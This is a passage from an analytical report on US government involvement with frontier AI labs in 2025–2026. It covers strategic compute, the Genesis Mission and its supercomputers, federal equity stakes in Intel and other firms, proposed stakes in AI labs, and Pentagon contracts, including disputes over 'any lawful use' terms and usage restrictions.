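Altman had also suggested that the government might build and own computing capacity. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, took up this idea in a letter to the leaders of both parties in Congress on May 26, 2026. Lehane (2026) urged them to fix a shortage of "strategic compute", meaning chips, data centres, power and technical staff that the government keeps ready to run frontier models. He compared this capacity to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil. He named no sum and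 did not ask for help with OpenAI's debts.

Lehane's best example was Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the lab that helped design the first atomic bomb. Because the laboratory already had the machine, its researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model securely on national security work soon after the model came out. Lehane argued that models improve within months while new computing capacity takes much longer to build, so an agency that waits for a better model before ordering chips will always get them too late.

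This is a reasonable case for public computing capacity, and it differs from a backstop because the government would own an asset. The comparison with oil is weaker because oil can be stored for decades, while AI chips become outdated within a few years. Lehane himself wanted the supply to be "refreshable", so the government would have to keep buying chips, and OpenAI would be one of the few companies with models worth running on them. A reliable federal customer would also make it easier for OpenAI to borrow, though much less directly than a guarantee would.

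### How the Genesis Mission works

The government itself does more in the Genesis Mission than in Stargate. In Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump told the Energy Department to build an "American Science and Security Platform". The department's 17 national laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers and decades of research data.

The platform is supposed to connect these resources. Researchers would use federal data to train AI models for fields such as materials science and biology. AI agents would propose hypotheses and plan experiments, and robotic laboratories would run some of the experiments and feed the results back to the models. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, called this a "closed-loop system" at the launch, according to the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven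 Genesis Mission* (2025). The official goal was to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

Trump gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify the computers it could use, 120 days to choose the first data and models, and 240 days to review its robotic laboratories. It was to "seek to demonstrate" the platform on at least one challenge by August 21, 2026, 270 days after the order. This deadline was fairly soft and depended on Congress providing the money.

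The order gave the department no power over AI companies. It told officials to write standard agreements on sharing data and models, and to settle who would own any inventions. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia. They were memoranda of understanding, which left each company free to decide what to contribute.

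By November 2026, about 70 organisations had joined the mission's consortium, and industry had committed $2.5 billion in computing power, model access and other help (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Companies would give much of this as their own products, so the total depends partly on how they price them. The contributions are also good marketing, because scientists who learn to use a company's model may later pay for it.

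### The machines

In autumn 2025, shortly before Trump's order, the Energy Department announced nine supercomputers at three laboratories. The department would share the cost with companies, which would get some of the computing time in return, according to Friedland (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These were the six most important:

| Machine | Laboratory | Main hardware | Original target |
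|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox | Argonne, Illinois | 10,000 Nvidia chips | 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne, Illinois | 100,000 Nvidia chips | Not specified |
| Lux | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | AMD chips | Early 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | AMD chips in a system built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise | 2028 |
| Mission | Los Alamos, New Mexico | Nvidia chips in a system built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise | 2027 |
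| Vision | Los Alamos, New Mexico | Nvidia chips in a system built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise | 2027 |

The shared funding was meant to get machines running sooner than ordinary procurement would. AMD invested in Lux alongside the department, and TechInformed's *US Department of Energy and AMD to deploy two AI supercomputers* puts the combined value of Lux and Discovery at more than $1 billion. The laboratories did not disclose how much each side would pay, so it is hard to judge whether the public got a good deal.

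Lux missed its early-2026 target and was still under construction in July. StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* gave October as the expected start for its first projects. Lux was running by late November. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) lists it as the mission's first deployed supercomputer and presents its coming online in less than a year as an achievement.

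### Money and results

The order provided no funding. The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 fiscal year, but both chambers rejected the request, Wilkinson reports. A Senate draft in November included at most $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three offices. Congress had not passed a final budget, so the department was still operating at 2026 funding levels under the stopgap law.

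Other agencies have promised more than $5 billion, but they can only spend what Congress gives them, and they already had research programmes. The pledge came as overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). Some scientists therefore worried that Genesis would take money from other research. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) notes that Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting funds.

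A $293 million funding competition in March 2026 drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. By October the department had chosen 297 projects involving 369 institutions. In one, Brookhaven National Laboratory and its partners plan to simulate up to a billion electric grid situations within a day to help utilities decide what to build. In another, Idaho National Laboratory leads 32 partners that want to use AI to design, license and run nuclear plants.

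These are mostly inputs to research. The projects, especially those that were waiting for Lux, have had little time to produce discoveries. Nobody can yet tell whether American science is on course to double its productivity. Much of the early work is unglamorous. Gil told Wilkinson that preparing old datasets for AI still required a huge effort.

Gil wants Congress to fund the mission and write it into law, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). He describes it as a decade-long project, but without a law, the next president could end it as easily as Trump ended Biden's reporting rule.

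### A federal machine beside a lab's

Solstice is the largest computer in the federal plan, so using it to compare the government's capacity with a frontier lab's favors the government. One "H100-equivalent" is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip in the simple arithmetic that AI uses. Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings at Abilene held about 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, or 255,000 H100-equivalents. Solstice is due to have about the same number of Blackwell chips, so it should have about the same capacity.

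| Computing capacity | H100-equivalents | Solstice as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Solstice, once complete | about 255,000 | – |
| Abilene, November 2026 | 1,019,000 | 25% |
| All of OpenAI, end of 2025 | about 1,700,000 | 15% |
| All AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 | about 20,000,000 | 1.3% |

The OpenAI and world totals are estimates from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which also projects that OpenAI's capacity will grow about fourfold again in 2026. That would bring it to nearly seven million H100-equivalents, and Solstice would equal less than 4 percent of that. Adding Equinox would increase the federal total by a tenth.

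The comparison exaggerates the government's weakness in two ways. Many physics simulations need much more precise arithmetic than AI does, and H100-equivalents don't measure how well a computer handles it. OpenAI also uses much of its capacity to serve customers, while a national laboratory can devote a machine to research. But for training a frontier model, Solstice would be well behind what OpenAI already has.

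Cost explains much of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that the first two Abilene buildings and their chips cost $7.8 billion, more than six times what the White House requested for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The department can afford machines on the scale of Solstice only if companies help pay for them, and those companies will want some of the computing time.

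### Is either one a Manhattan Project?

Trump's order called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". McKenzie (2025) of the American Institute of Physics reported that officials also compared the effort's scale to that of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. The Energy Department does have a link to the Manhattan Project, which founded several of its laboratories. But the Manhattan Project had one commander, strict secrecy, public funding and a weapon as its goal, and Genesis has little of any of these.

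General Leslie Groves had authority over the whole Manhattan Project, including its sites, contractors and security. The Genesis Mission divides that role among several officials. The energy secretary carries out the mission within his department, the president's science adviser provides "general leadership", and Gil manages the daily work. About 20 agencies take part, each with its own budget and priorities. Nobody in this structure can tell OpenAI or Google what to build. Stargate is even less centralized, because its owners differ from site to site and one of its partners, Oracle, sells computing power to OpenAI's competitors.

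Genesis and Stargate are less secret than the Manhattan Project, most of whose workers didn't know what they were making. The Energy Department publicises the projects it funds under Genesis, invites universities to apply, and has agreed to a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan. Some Genesis work is classified, and the Mission supercomputer will simulate nuclear weapons, but the department's laboratories were doing that kind of work long before Genesis. Epoch AI tracks Stargate's progress with satellite photographs.

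The US government spent about $2 billion on the atomic bomb, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. Stargate's Abilene site alone has already cost about that much, but Stargate is owned by private investors and lenders. The Genesis Mission is a government program, but Congress has been reluctant to give it even $1.2 billion.

The Genesis order does not mention AGI. Its main subjects include energy, biotechnology, critical materials and quantum computing. This became less clear in 2026, when the Energy Department started using "Super Intelligence" for what it had previously called AI. It applies the term to Lux and the electric-grid simulations, neither of which is superintelligence in the usual sense. Stargate is closer to the AGI scenarios in its purpose, because OpenAI wants the computing power partly to build AGI. But that is the company's goal, and the government has not taken charge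 of it.

Neither Stargate nor the Genesis Mission is much like the single merged project that Aschenbrenner predicted. Genesis is somewhat more like Apollo, which was also public and civilian, though Apollo had a clear goal and far more money.

Genesis could still make a national project easier to start. The Energy Department has secure sites, cleared scientists and working relationships with the main labs, and Harris and Harris had named it the most likely choice if one department had to lead. But it lacks enough computing power, and people who know how to train frontier models. In *AI 2027*, the government solves the computing shortage by moving competitors' chips to OpenBrain. Under Genesis, companies instead give computing power to government scientists, and the companies decide how much.

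## Government shares in chip firms and the talk of shares in AI labs

The government did not invest in Stargate, but during 2025 it took stakes in several companies that make chips or the materials that industry and the armed forces need. The biggest was about 10% of Intel. By mid-2026, President Trump was also talking about taking shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

### How the government bought into Intel

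Intel designs advanced processors and manufactures them in the United States. It was in trouble by 2025, and its share price had fallen 60 percent the year before. The Biden administration had awarded it large grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, but had paid out only $2.2 billion.

In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China, then met him in the Oval Office on August 11. That month a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarises court documents reported by WIRED, including Intel's notes of the call. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said he could not predict the consequences. He also told Intel to consider how much the administration's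 support would help it, including with customers. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive in their current form. The directors approved the deal two days later.

The two sides signed on August 22. The government released money it had already promised, and Intel gave it new shares in return. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, sets out the two parts:

| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share |
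|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid CHIPS Act grants | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million | $20.00 |
| Total | $8.870 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 |

Intel received the grant money and issued the first group of shares on August 27. The rest of the shares went into escrow, and the government gets them as it makes the Secure Enclave payments. The two groups together came to 9.9 percent of the company.

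The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information. It must vote for the board's nominees and proposals unless a proposal would break the agreement, make it hard for Intel to meet its obligations under it, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government. The government could not sell any shares for a year, and after that it can sell only through broad public offerings.

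One term of the government's deal with Intel gives the company a strong reason to keep its factories. If Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business, which makes chips for itself and other companies, within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. At the price on November 6, 2026, those shares would be worth about $8.7 billion more than the government would pay for them, and that gain would come at the expense of other shareholders.

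Trump said the United States had paid nothing for its stake in Intel. That is roughly true if one counts only new spending, since the government already owed Intel the money as long as the company met the conditions, but the government gave up most of those conditions. According to Intel, the deal also cancelled the government's rights to claw back the earlier $2.2 billion and to share in profits from the projects it had funded.

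The government's stake in Intel was worth about $61 billion when the company's share price peaked on June 22, 2026. By November 6 it was worth about $24 billion, still 2.75 times what the government had paid (Phillips, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, 2026). The government's percentage ownership has probably fallen too, because Intel sold about 242 million new shares in August (Intel, *Current Report (Form 8-K)*, 2026).

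A court could still undo the deal. In March 2026 an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued the board and the Commerce Department, calling the sale illegal and "extortionary" (Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026)). Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. A federal judge in Delaware is due to hear the case on December 10.

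### The other stakes and their legal basis

By July 2026 the administration had announced $26.7 billion of investments in thirty deals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio*. Intel accounts for a third of the money. Many of the other companies mine or process minerals that China dominates.

The Pentagon's deal with the rare-earth producer MP Materials came a month before Intel's and gave the government much more say. The Pentagon got $400 million of preferred stock and the right to acquire further shares, which could bring its stake to 15 percent. In return, it promised to support a minimum price for the company's main product for ten years and to ensure that every magnet from a planned factory had a buyer. According to Mason, Sainz and colleagues in *Inside the MP Materials Deal*, the company agreed to get the Pentagon's consent before nominating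 a foreign citizen to its board or making certain share and asset deals.

xLight, a startup, is developing a new kind of laser for the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. It agreed in December 2025 to give the Commerce Department $150 million of equity for the same amount in CHIPS Act funding (Manufacturing Dive (2025)). The department signed the final award in June 2026, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026).

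To get shares in companies, officials have used whichever existing law let them give a company money or block its plans. For Lithium Americas, they renegotiated an existing loan (Financier Worldwide's *The legal playbook behind America’s new industrial equity deals*). For the magnet maker Vulcan Elements, they combined a new Pentagon loan with CHIPS Act money (Washington Examiner's *List*).

| Company | What the government received | Legal power |
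|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9 percent, with a duty to vote with the board | CHIPS Act and Secure Enclave funding; no stated basis for turning grants into shares |
| MP Materials | Preferred stock and warrants, up to 15 percent | Defense Production Act, Title III |
| xLight | $150 million of equity, under the letter of intent | CHIPS Act |
| Lithium Americas | Warrants for 5 percent | Changes to an Energy Department loan |
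| Vulcan Elements | An ownership stake | Pentagon lending and the CHIPS Act |
| US Steel | A "golden share" with a veto over major decisions | A condition of its sale to Japan's Nippon Steel |

On July 29, 2026, the Commerce Department signed letters of intent to give seven chip companies $874 million in exchange for a minority, non-controlling stake in each (NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*). The department still had to approve the final awards.

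Most of these deals are legally vulnerable because the laws behind them mention grants, loans and purchases, but not owning companies. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026), only one of the four agencies involved has clear authority to hold shares: the Development Finance Corporation, which Congress set up to invest abroad. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, a former Pentagon official calls the administration's reading of the law "potentially illegal". But she thinks public stakes can make sense where private investors won't pay for something the military needs, and she wants Congress to write rules for them. The House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would be a start, though its cap of just under 15 percent would have been slightly too low for the MP Materials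 deal.

### A share of chip sales to China

In August 2025 the government also arranged to collect money from chip companies without owning shares in them. Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay it 15 percent of their revenue from selling certain AI chips in China, which required export licences (Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia, AMD Reach Deal to Give US a Cut* (2025)). The deal covered Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308.

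In January 2026 Trump raised the rate to 25 percent and turned the charge into a tariff under Section 232, a law on imports that threaten national security. He applied the tariff only to certain advanced chips not meant for use in the United States (White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*). A company that imports a more powerful chip such as Nvidia's H200 and then sends it on to China may therefore owe 25 percent of the chip's value when it enters the United States.

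Critics have two main legal objections. The 2018 export control law forbids the government to charge a fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. Lawfare argues that a percentage of sales is such a fee, and that if it isn't, it is a tax, which only Congress can impose. The Constitution also bans any tax on goods "exported from any State", and Congress cannot waive the ban. In 1998 the Supreme Court applied it to a charge on cargo leaving American ports, although Congress had called the charge a user fee.

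The administration might answer that the companies agreed to pay, or that the new charge falls on imports. The Cato Institute notes that the constitutional objection is weaker for chips that go to China from another country, since no American state exports them. But the tariff depends on the chips passing through the United States, so the administration may have strengthened the constitutional objection while trying to avoid the objection about fees. The companies best placed to sue also have little reason to, because keeping 75 percent of their Chinese revenue is better for them than losing all of it.

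The arrangement also weakens the case for the controls. A payment to the US Treasury doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese army, and if the chip wouldn't help the army anyway, there is much less reason to require a licence.

### From chip firms to labs

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont socialist, argued in mid-2026 that the public should own part of the AI industry. A few days later, on June 5, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Many of his supporters had turned against the AI companies over job losses and the power of a few executives, which gave him a political reason to offer the public something.

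Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares. Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic did not take part. In early July, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested that each leading AI company give 5 percent of its equity to a US sovereign fund (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

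In a TIME magazine interview on September 28, published on October 1, Trump said he would not nationalise the labs. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them as it had with Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He also said the Intel stake had made the country about $60 billion, but the gain peaked at about $52 billion in June and had shrunk to $15.5 billion by early November.

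The government acquired its stakes in Intel and MP Materials through signed and completed agreements. At the time of the TIME interview, there was only a reported offer from OpenAI and a "maybe" from the president on shares in AI labs. Nobody had published terms covering who would hold the shares, whether they would carry votes, or what would happen to the dividends.

### Would it share the gains?

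The most popular argument for public stakes is that AI could make its owners extremely rich while putting other people out of work. Trump said in June that shares in the labs would make Americans rich too (Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*). His economic adviser Kevin Hassett had already called the Intel stake a "down payment on a sovereign wealth fund", which is a state investment fund like Norway's or Abu Dhabi's.

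A 5 percent public stake in the labs would not make people rich at valuations near today's. If a lab were worth $1 trillion, the public's share would be $50 billion, or about $150 per American. The stake would matter only if the labs became many times more valuable, as they might if they built AGI. Public shares are therefore best seen as insurance against a future in which a few companies earn much of the world's income.

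Congress could also tax AI profits without owning shares in the labs. The federal corporate tax already takes 21 percent of a company's taxable profits, a much larger claim than a 5 percent stake. But a lab that spends everything it earns on computing power has little profit to tax, while its shares may already be very valuable. A later Congress would also find it harder to give away shares quietly than to cut a tax rate.

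To get money from its shares, the government would have to sell them or receive dividends, and Congress would then have to decide how to spend it. Roytburg reports that federal budget rules count a share purchase as spending but have almost no way to record a gain, so the Intel stake's rise in value appeared in no budget document. The government's holdings are also not recorded in any central list. Congress set up a special inspector general and an oversight panel for the $700 billion bank rescue fund it created in 2008, but the new stakes have neither.

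### Owner and regulator

A government that owned part of a lab would profit when the lab did well, so it might hesitate to restrict the lab. Abdullahi (2026) raised this conflict in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, when the idea of a 5 percent stake became public. The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares, licenses chip exports and tests frontier models through CAISI. If it also held shares in OpenAI, it would lose money by delaying one of OpenAI's models and might make money by delaying a competitor's.

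Altman's version partly answers this, because equal stakes in every leading lab would give officials less reason to favour one. But officials would still have a financial reason to avoid any rule that slowed the whole industry, and to protect the existing labs from newcomers. They would also find it harder to let a lab fail, which matters because OpenAI had already raised the idea of federal support for its borrowing.

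A defender could say that the conflict already exists, because the government taxes successful companies and presidents like rising share prices. A small stake would add little to that, and an independent fund with no role in regulation could hold it. This is fair, but the existing stakes give little confidence that the administration would set up such a fund. Ethics filings show that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after his administration made the company's success a government goal. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his assets are in a trust managed by his children.

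*Evaluating a new tool*, a paper from the think tank Employ America, proposes four questions to ask of any public stake: whether it has defensible legal authority, whether it has a clear purpose, whether another tool would work better, and whether the government has decided in advance how it will sell. The case for a stake in the AI labs is weakest on the question of purpose. A fund for sharing wealth should be passive and hold shares for decades, while a stake meant to influence safety decisions would need votes and information. Trump and Altman have talked mostly about the money.

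### Do shares bring control?

In *AI 2027*, a contract gives officials their powers on the Oversight Committee, so the government doesn't need to buy shares. A stake like the one in Intel would provide none of those powers. Officials would have to vote with the lab's board on most matters and would have no right to know about a model the lab was keeping to itself.

A larger stake wouldn't necessarily give the government more control, because control depends on the rights that come with the shares. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27 percent of it, but a nonprofit foundation with a slightly smaller stake had the right to appoint the board. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests* describes a wide range of voting terms in the administration's deals, from agreeing to vote with management to keeping an independent vote.

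The golden share in US Steel is a better template for anyone who wants control. It resembles the special share on Cheng and Katzke's list. If such a share covered model releases, one official could stop a launch without a new law or a finding that the model was dangerous. That would be a large power to create by private contract. But the government could only block releases, whereas the Oversight Committee can also decide what the lab does next. The veto also wouldn't cover a model the lab used only internally.

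The Intel deal also suggests that the government may not need shares to put pressure on a company. Shapiro's warnings worked before the government owned any of Intel, because the administration controlled the company's grants and could influence its customers. A frontier lab is in a similar position if it needs export licences, federal contracts or faster permits. This pressure has limits, however. Tan still had his job a year after Trump publicly told him to resign, even though the government was by then one of Intel's largest shareholders. OpenBrain's chief executive similarly keeps his job in *AI 2027*.

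## Federal contracts with AI labs

The government has been a customer of some frontier labs since 2024, though it owns no shares in any of them. A contract can give officials regular briefings on a lab's models and a say in how the armed forces may use them, which a passive shareholding would not.

### The Pentagon awards of 2025

In June 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. A month later it reached agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each also worth up to $200 million. The department's central AI office, CDAO (2025), wanted the four companies to develop AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The award notices specified prototypes for both "warfighting and enterprise domains", meaning combat and administrative work.

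The $200 million was a ceiling, and the department committed only $1,999,998 to OpenAI at the start. According to the contract database HigherGov, the department had extended the agreement by a year and added one dollar by the end of March 2026. Anthropic received the same initial sum. Actual spending may be higher, because the database may lack later amendments. The awards are "other transaction" agreements, which don't have to appear on the government's main spending website, as Poulson points out. Other parts of the military buy AI separately. In October 2025 Cyber Command agreed to pay OpenAI up to $3.5 million for training on an AI platform, more than the total recorded under the company's main award.

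The public learned the terms only after a news outlet sued for them. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted. All four agreements let the department brief the labs on military operations and threats. In return, the labs brief the department on how well their models perform, run tabletop exercises with officials, and forecast the risks of upcoming models so that the department can "avoid strategic surprise".

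Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products. She wanted independent assessments instead. CAISI could provide some of these if the labs cooperated.

### Almost free for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, got much lower prices. In August 2025 it announced that any federal agency could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 (GSA, 2025). Anthropic then offered Claude to all three branches of government, also for $1. Google and xAI charged even less, at 47 and 42 cents per agency.

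At these prices the labs were taking a loss to win customers. Federal employees who get used to one company's model may want to keep it when the discount ends, and their agency will then have to pay the full price or retrain them. The reseller Carahsoft listed August 10, 2026 as the last day of both the $1 Claude offer and the access it included. According to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), President Trump had by then told agencies to stop using Claude, though many still did in some capacity.

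### GenAI.mil

On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a secure website where its three million military and civilian personnel can use commercial AI models. The first was Google's Gemini. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some staff suspected a cyberattack when they saw a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI".

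The department had just 80,000 AI users that month, according to its technology chief, Emil Michael (DefenseScoop, 2026). GenAI.mil had 1.3 million by May 2026 and 1.7 million by the end of August. These totals count people who have tried the platform but don't measure how much they use it. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took him four hours on government systems, where he couldn't build agents or connect the AI to his inbox. But the department said its personnel had already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents.

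ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026, more than six months after OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan. All the models on the platform handle sensitive but unclassified information.

### The move to classified networks

Claude was used on classified networks before models from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Anthropic had agreed to integrate it with software from Palantir, a data analytics company already approved for classified work. The other three companies' models were still not in use on those networks in early March 2026, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

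This left the military dependent on one lab, which Michael later called a mistake whatever one thought of Anthropic. xAI and OpenAI reached deals for classified work in late February, as the department's talks with Anthropic were breaking down. On May 1 the department announced agreements with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and the startup Reflection. The agreements cover networks for secret data and the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026).

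Congress knows little about the terms. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in July to request the full text of all eight agreements. She asked whether the department had offered any of the companies terms that it had refused Anthropic, and why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model.

### What a buyer can control

A contract can include almost any terms the buyer and seller agree on. In a contract with an AI lab, the most important terms cover access to models, priority over other customers, security and permitted uses.

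In a strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), dated January 9, Hegseth said the department should have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. The rule doesn't entitle the military to a model that a lab hasn't released, although officials might learn from the briefings under the 2025 agreements that one is coming.

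Priority access to a lab's computing power would matter most in a crisis, when the military might need capacity that the lab had promised to others. A priority rating under the Defense Production Act could put the military's orders first, but the public records of the OpenAI and Anthropic awards don't mention one. Contracts can also require a lab to protect its model weights or vet its staff.

The terms on permitted uses have caused the most trouble. AI companies normally require all customers to follow a usage policy. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon went further and ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, restrictions the Pentagon knew about when it signed.

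### "Any lawful use"

In a January memo, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by July 8. He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Under these terms, the military may use a model in any way the government considers lawful, and the lab has no separate right to object.

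Hegseth had a reasonable argument for this. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) accepts that a supplier who can forbid particular uses during a military operation poses a real reliability problem. Elected leaders also have a better claim than a company to decide how a country defends itself.

An "any lawful use" clause is only as protective as the laws behind it, and those laws permit a great deal. Warren pointed out that no statute bans lethal autonomous weapons, and that the department regularly buys large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information. Congress wrote most of the relevant laws before machines could analyze such data. Pentagon policy does require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department could rewrite that policy without asking Congress.

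The memo also dealt with "woke AI", the subject of Trump's July 2025 order. That order's neutrality rule exempted national security systems, but Hegseth set a similar condition himself. He gave the department's AI office 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them another primary criterion for buying. The heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" covers both this condition, which concerns what a model tells its users, and the lawful-use clause, which concerns what its maker can forbid them to do. Elsewhere in the memo, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

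Even with an "any lawful use" clause, a model may refuse a request because its maker trained it to. The Pentagon seems to have noticed this. In a contract document that the government released in the lawsuit, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI said the document was a draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the final agreement doesn't contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

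According to Klare, a national security memorandum Trump issued on June 6, 2026, gave agencies another way to discipline suppliers by letting the government end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against administration policy. It also bans using advanced AI for unlawful surveillance of citizens, which adds little because such surveillance was already illegal.

### Who holds what in late 2026

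| Lab | 2025 Pentagon award | GenAI.mil | Classified networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $200 million, now running to June 2027 | Since August 2026 | Agreement since February 2026 |
| Google | Up to $200 million | Since December 2025 | Agreement announced in May 2026 |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Up to $200 million | Since August 2026 | Agreement since February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Up to $200 million, signed for two years from July 2025 | Not available | The first lab there; the Pentagon has been replacing it |

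The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the May agreements allow "lawful operational use". OpenAI says its agreement also rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons. On September 10 Michael said the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models and expected to finish that month. He told Vincent that users of Maven, Palantir's military analysis system, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found Grok much faster.

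### How much leverage the money gives

A customer's bargaining power depends partly on how much the seller needs its money. If the Pentagon spent the full $200 million for each lab over two years, each would receive $100 million a year.

| Government money per year | Lab's annualised revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's award, if fully spent: $100 million | $10 billion (June 2025) | 1% |
| OpenAI's award, if fully spent: $100 million | about $50 billion (November 2026) | 0.2% |
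| OpenAI's award, as recorded: $1 million | about $50 billion (November 2026) | 0.002% |
| Anthropic's award, if fully spent: $100 million | $47 billion (May 2026) | 0.2% |
| All public-sector sales Anthropic expected in 2026: over $500 million | $47 billion (May 2026) | just over 1% |

The revenue figures for OpenAI come from Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) and The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* report Anthropic's own figures for its revenue. At its November revenue rate, OpenAI would take in the $2 million on record in about 21 minutes.

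By this measure the Pentagon has very little leverage, and it had less in 2026 than in 2025 because the labs grew so quickly. Losing the whole contract would barely affect a lab. But the calculation leaves out customers who also sell to the Pentagon. When the department turned against Anthropic, the company's finance chief said in a court filing that it might lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and others who depend on the department (Republic World, *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*). The conflict may also matter to investors. Anthropic's October IPO filing listed its conflict with the administration among the risks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026).

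The size of a contract doesn't measure how much the buyer needs the product. In February 2026 Claude was the only frontier model in use on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the Pentagon took more than six months to replace it. Having several suppliers will make it easier for the Pentagon to drop the next lab that refuses a contract term.

### The contract in AI 2027

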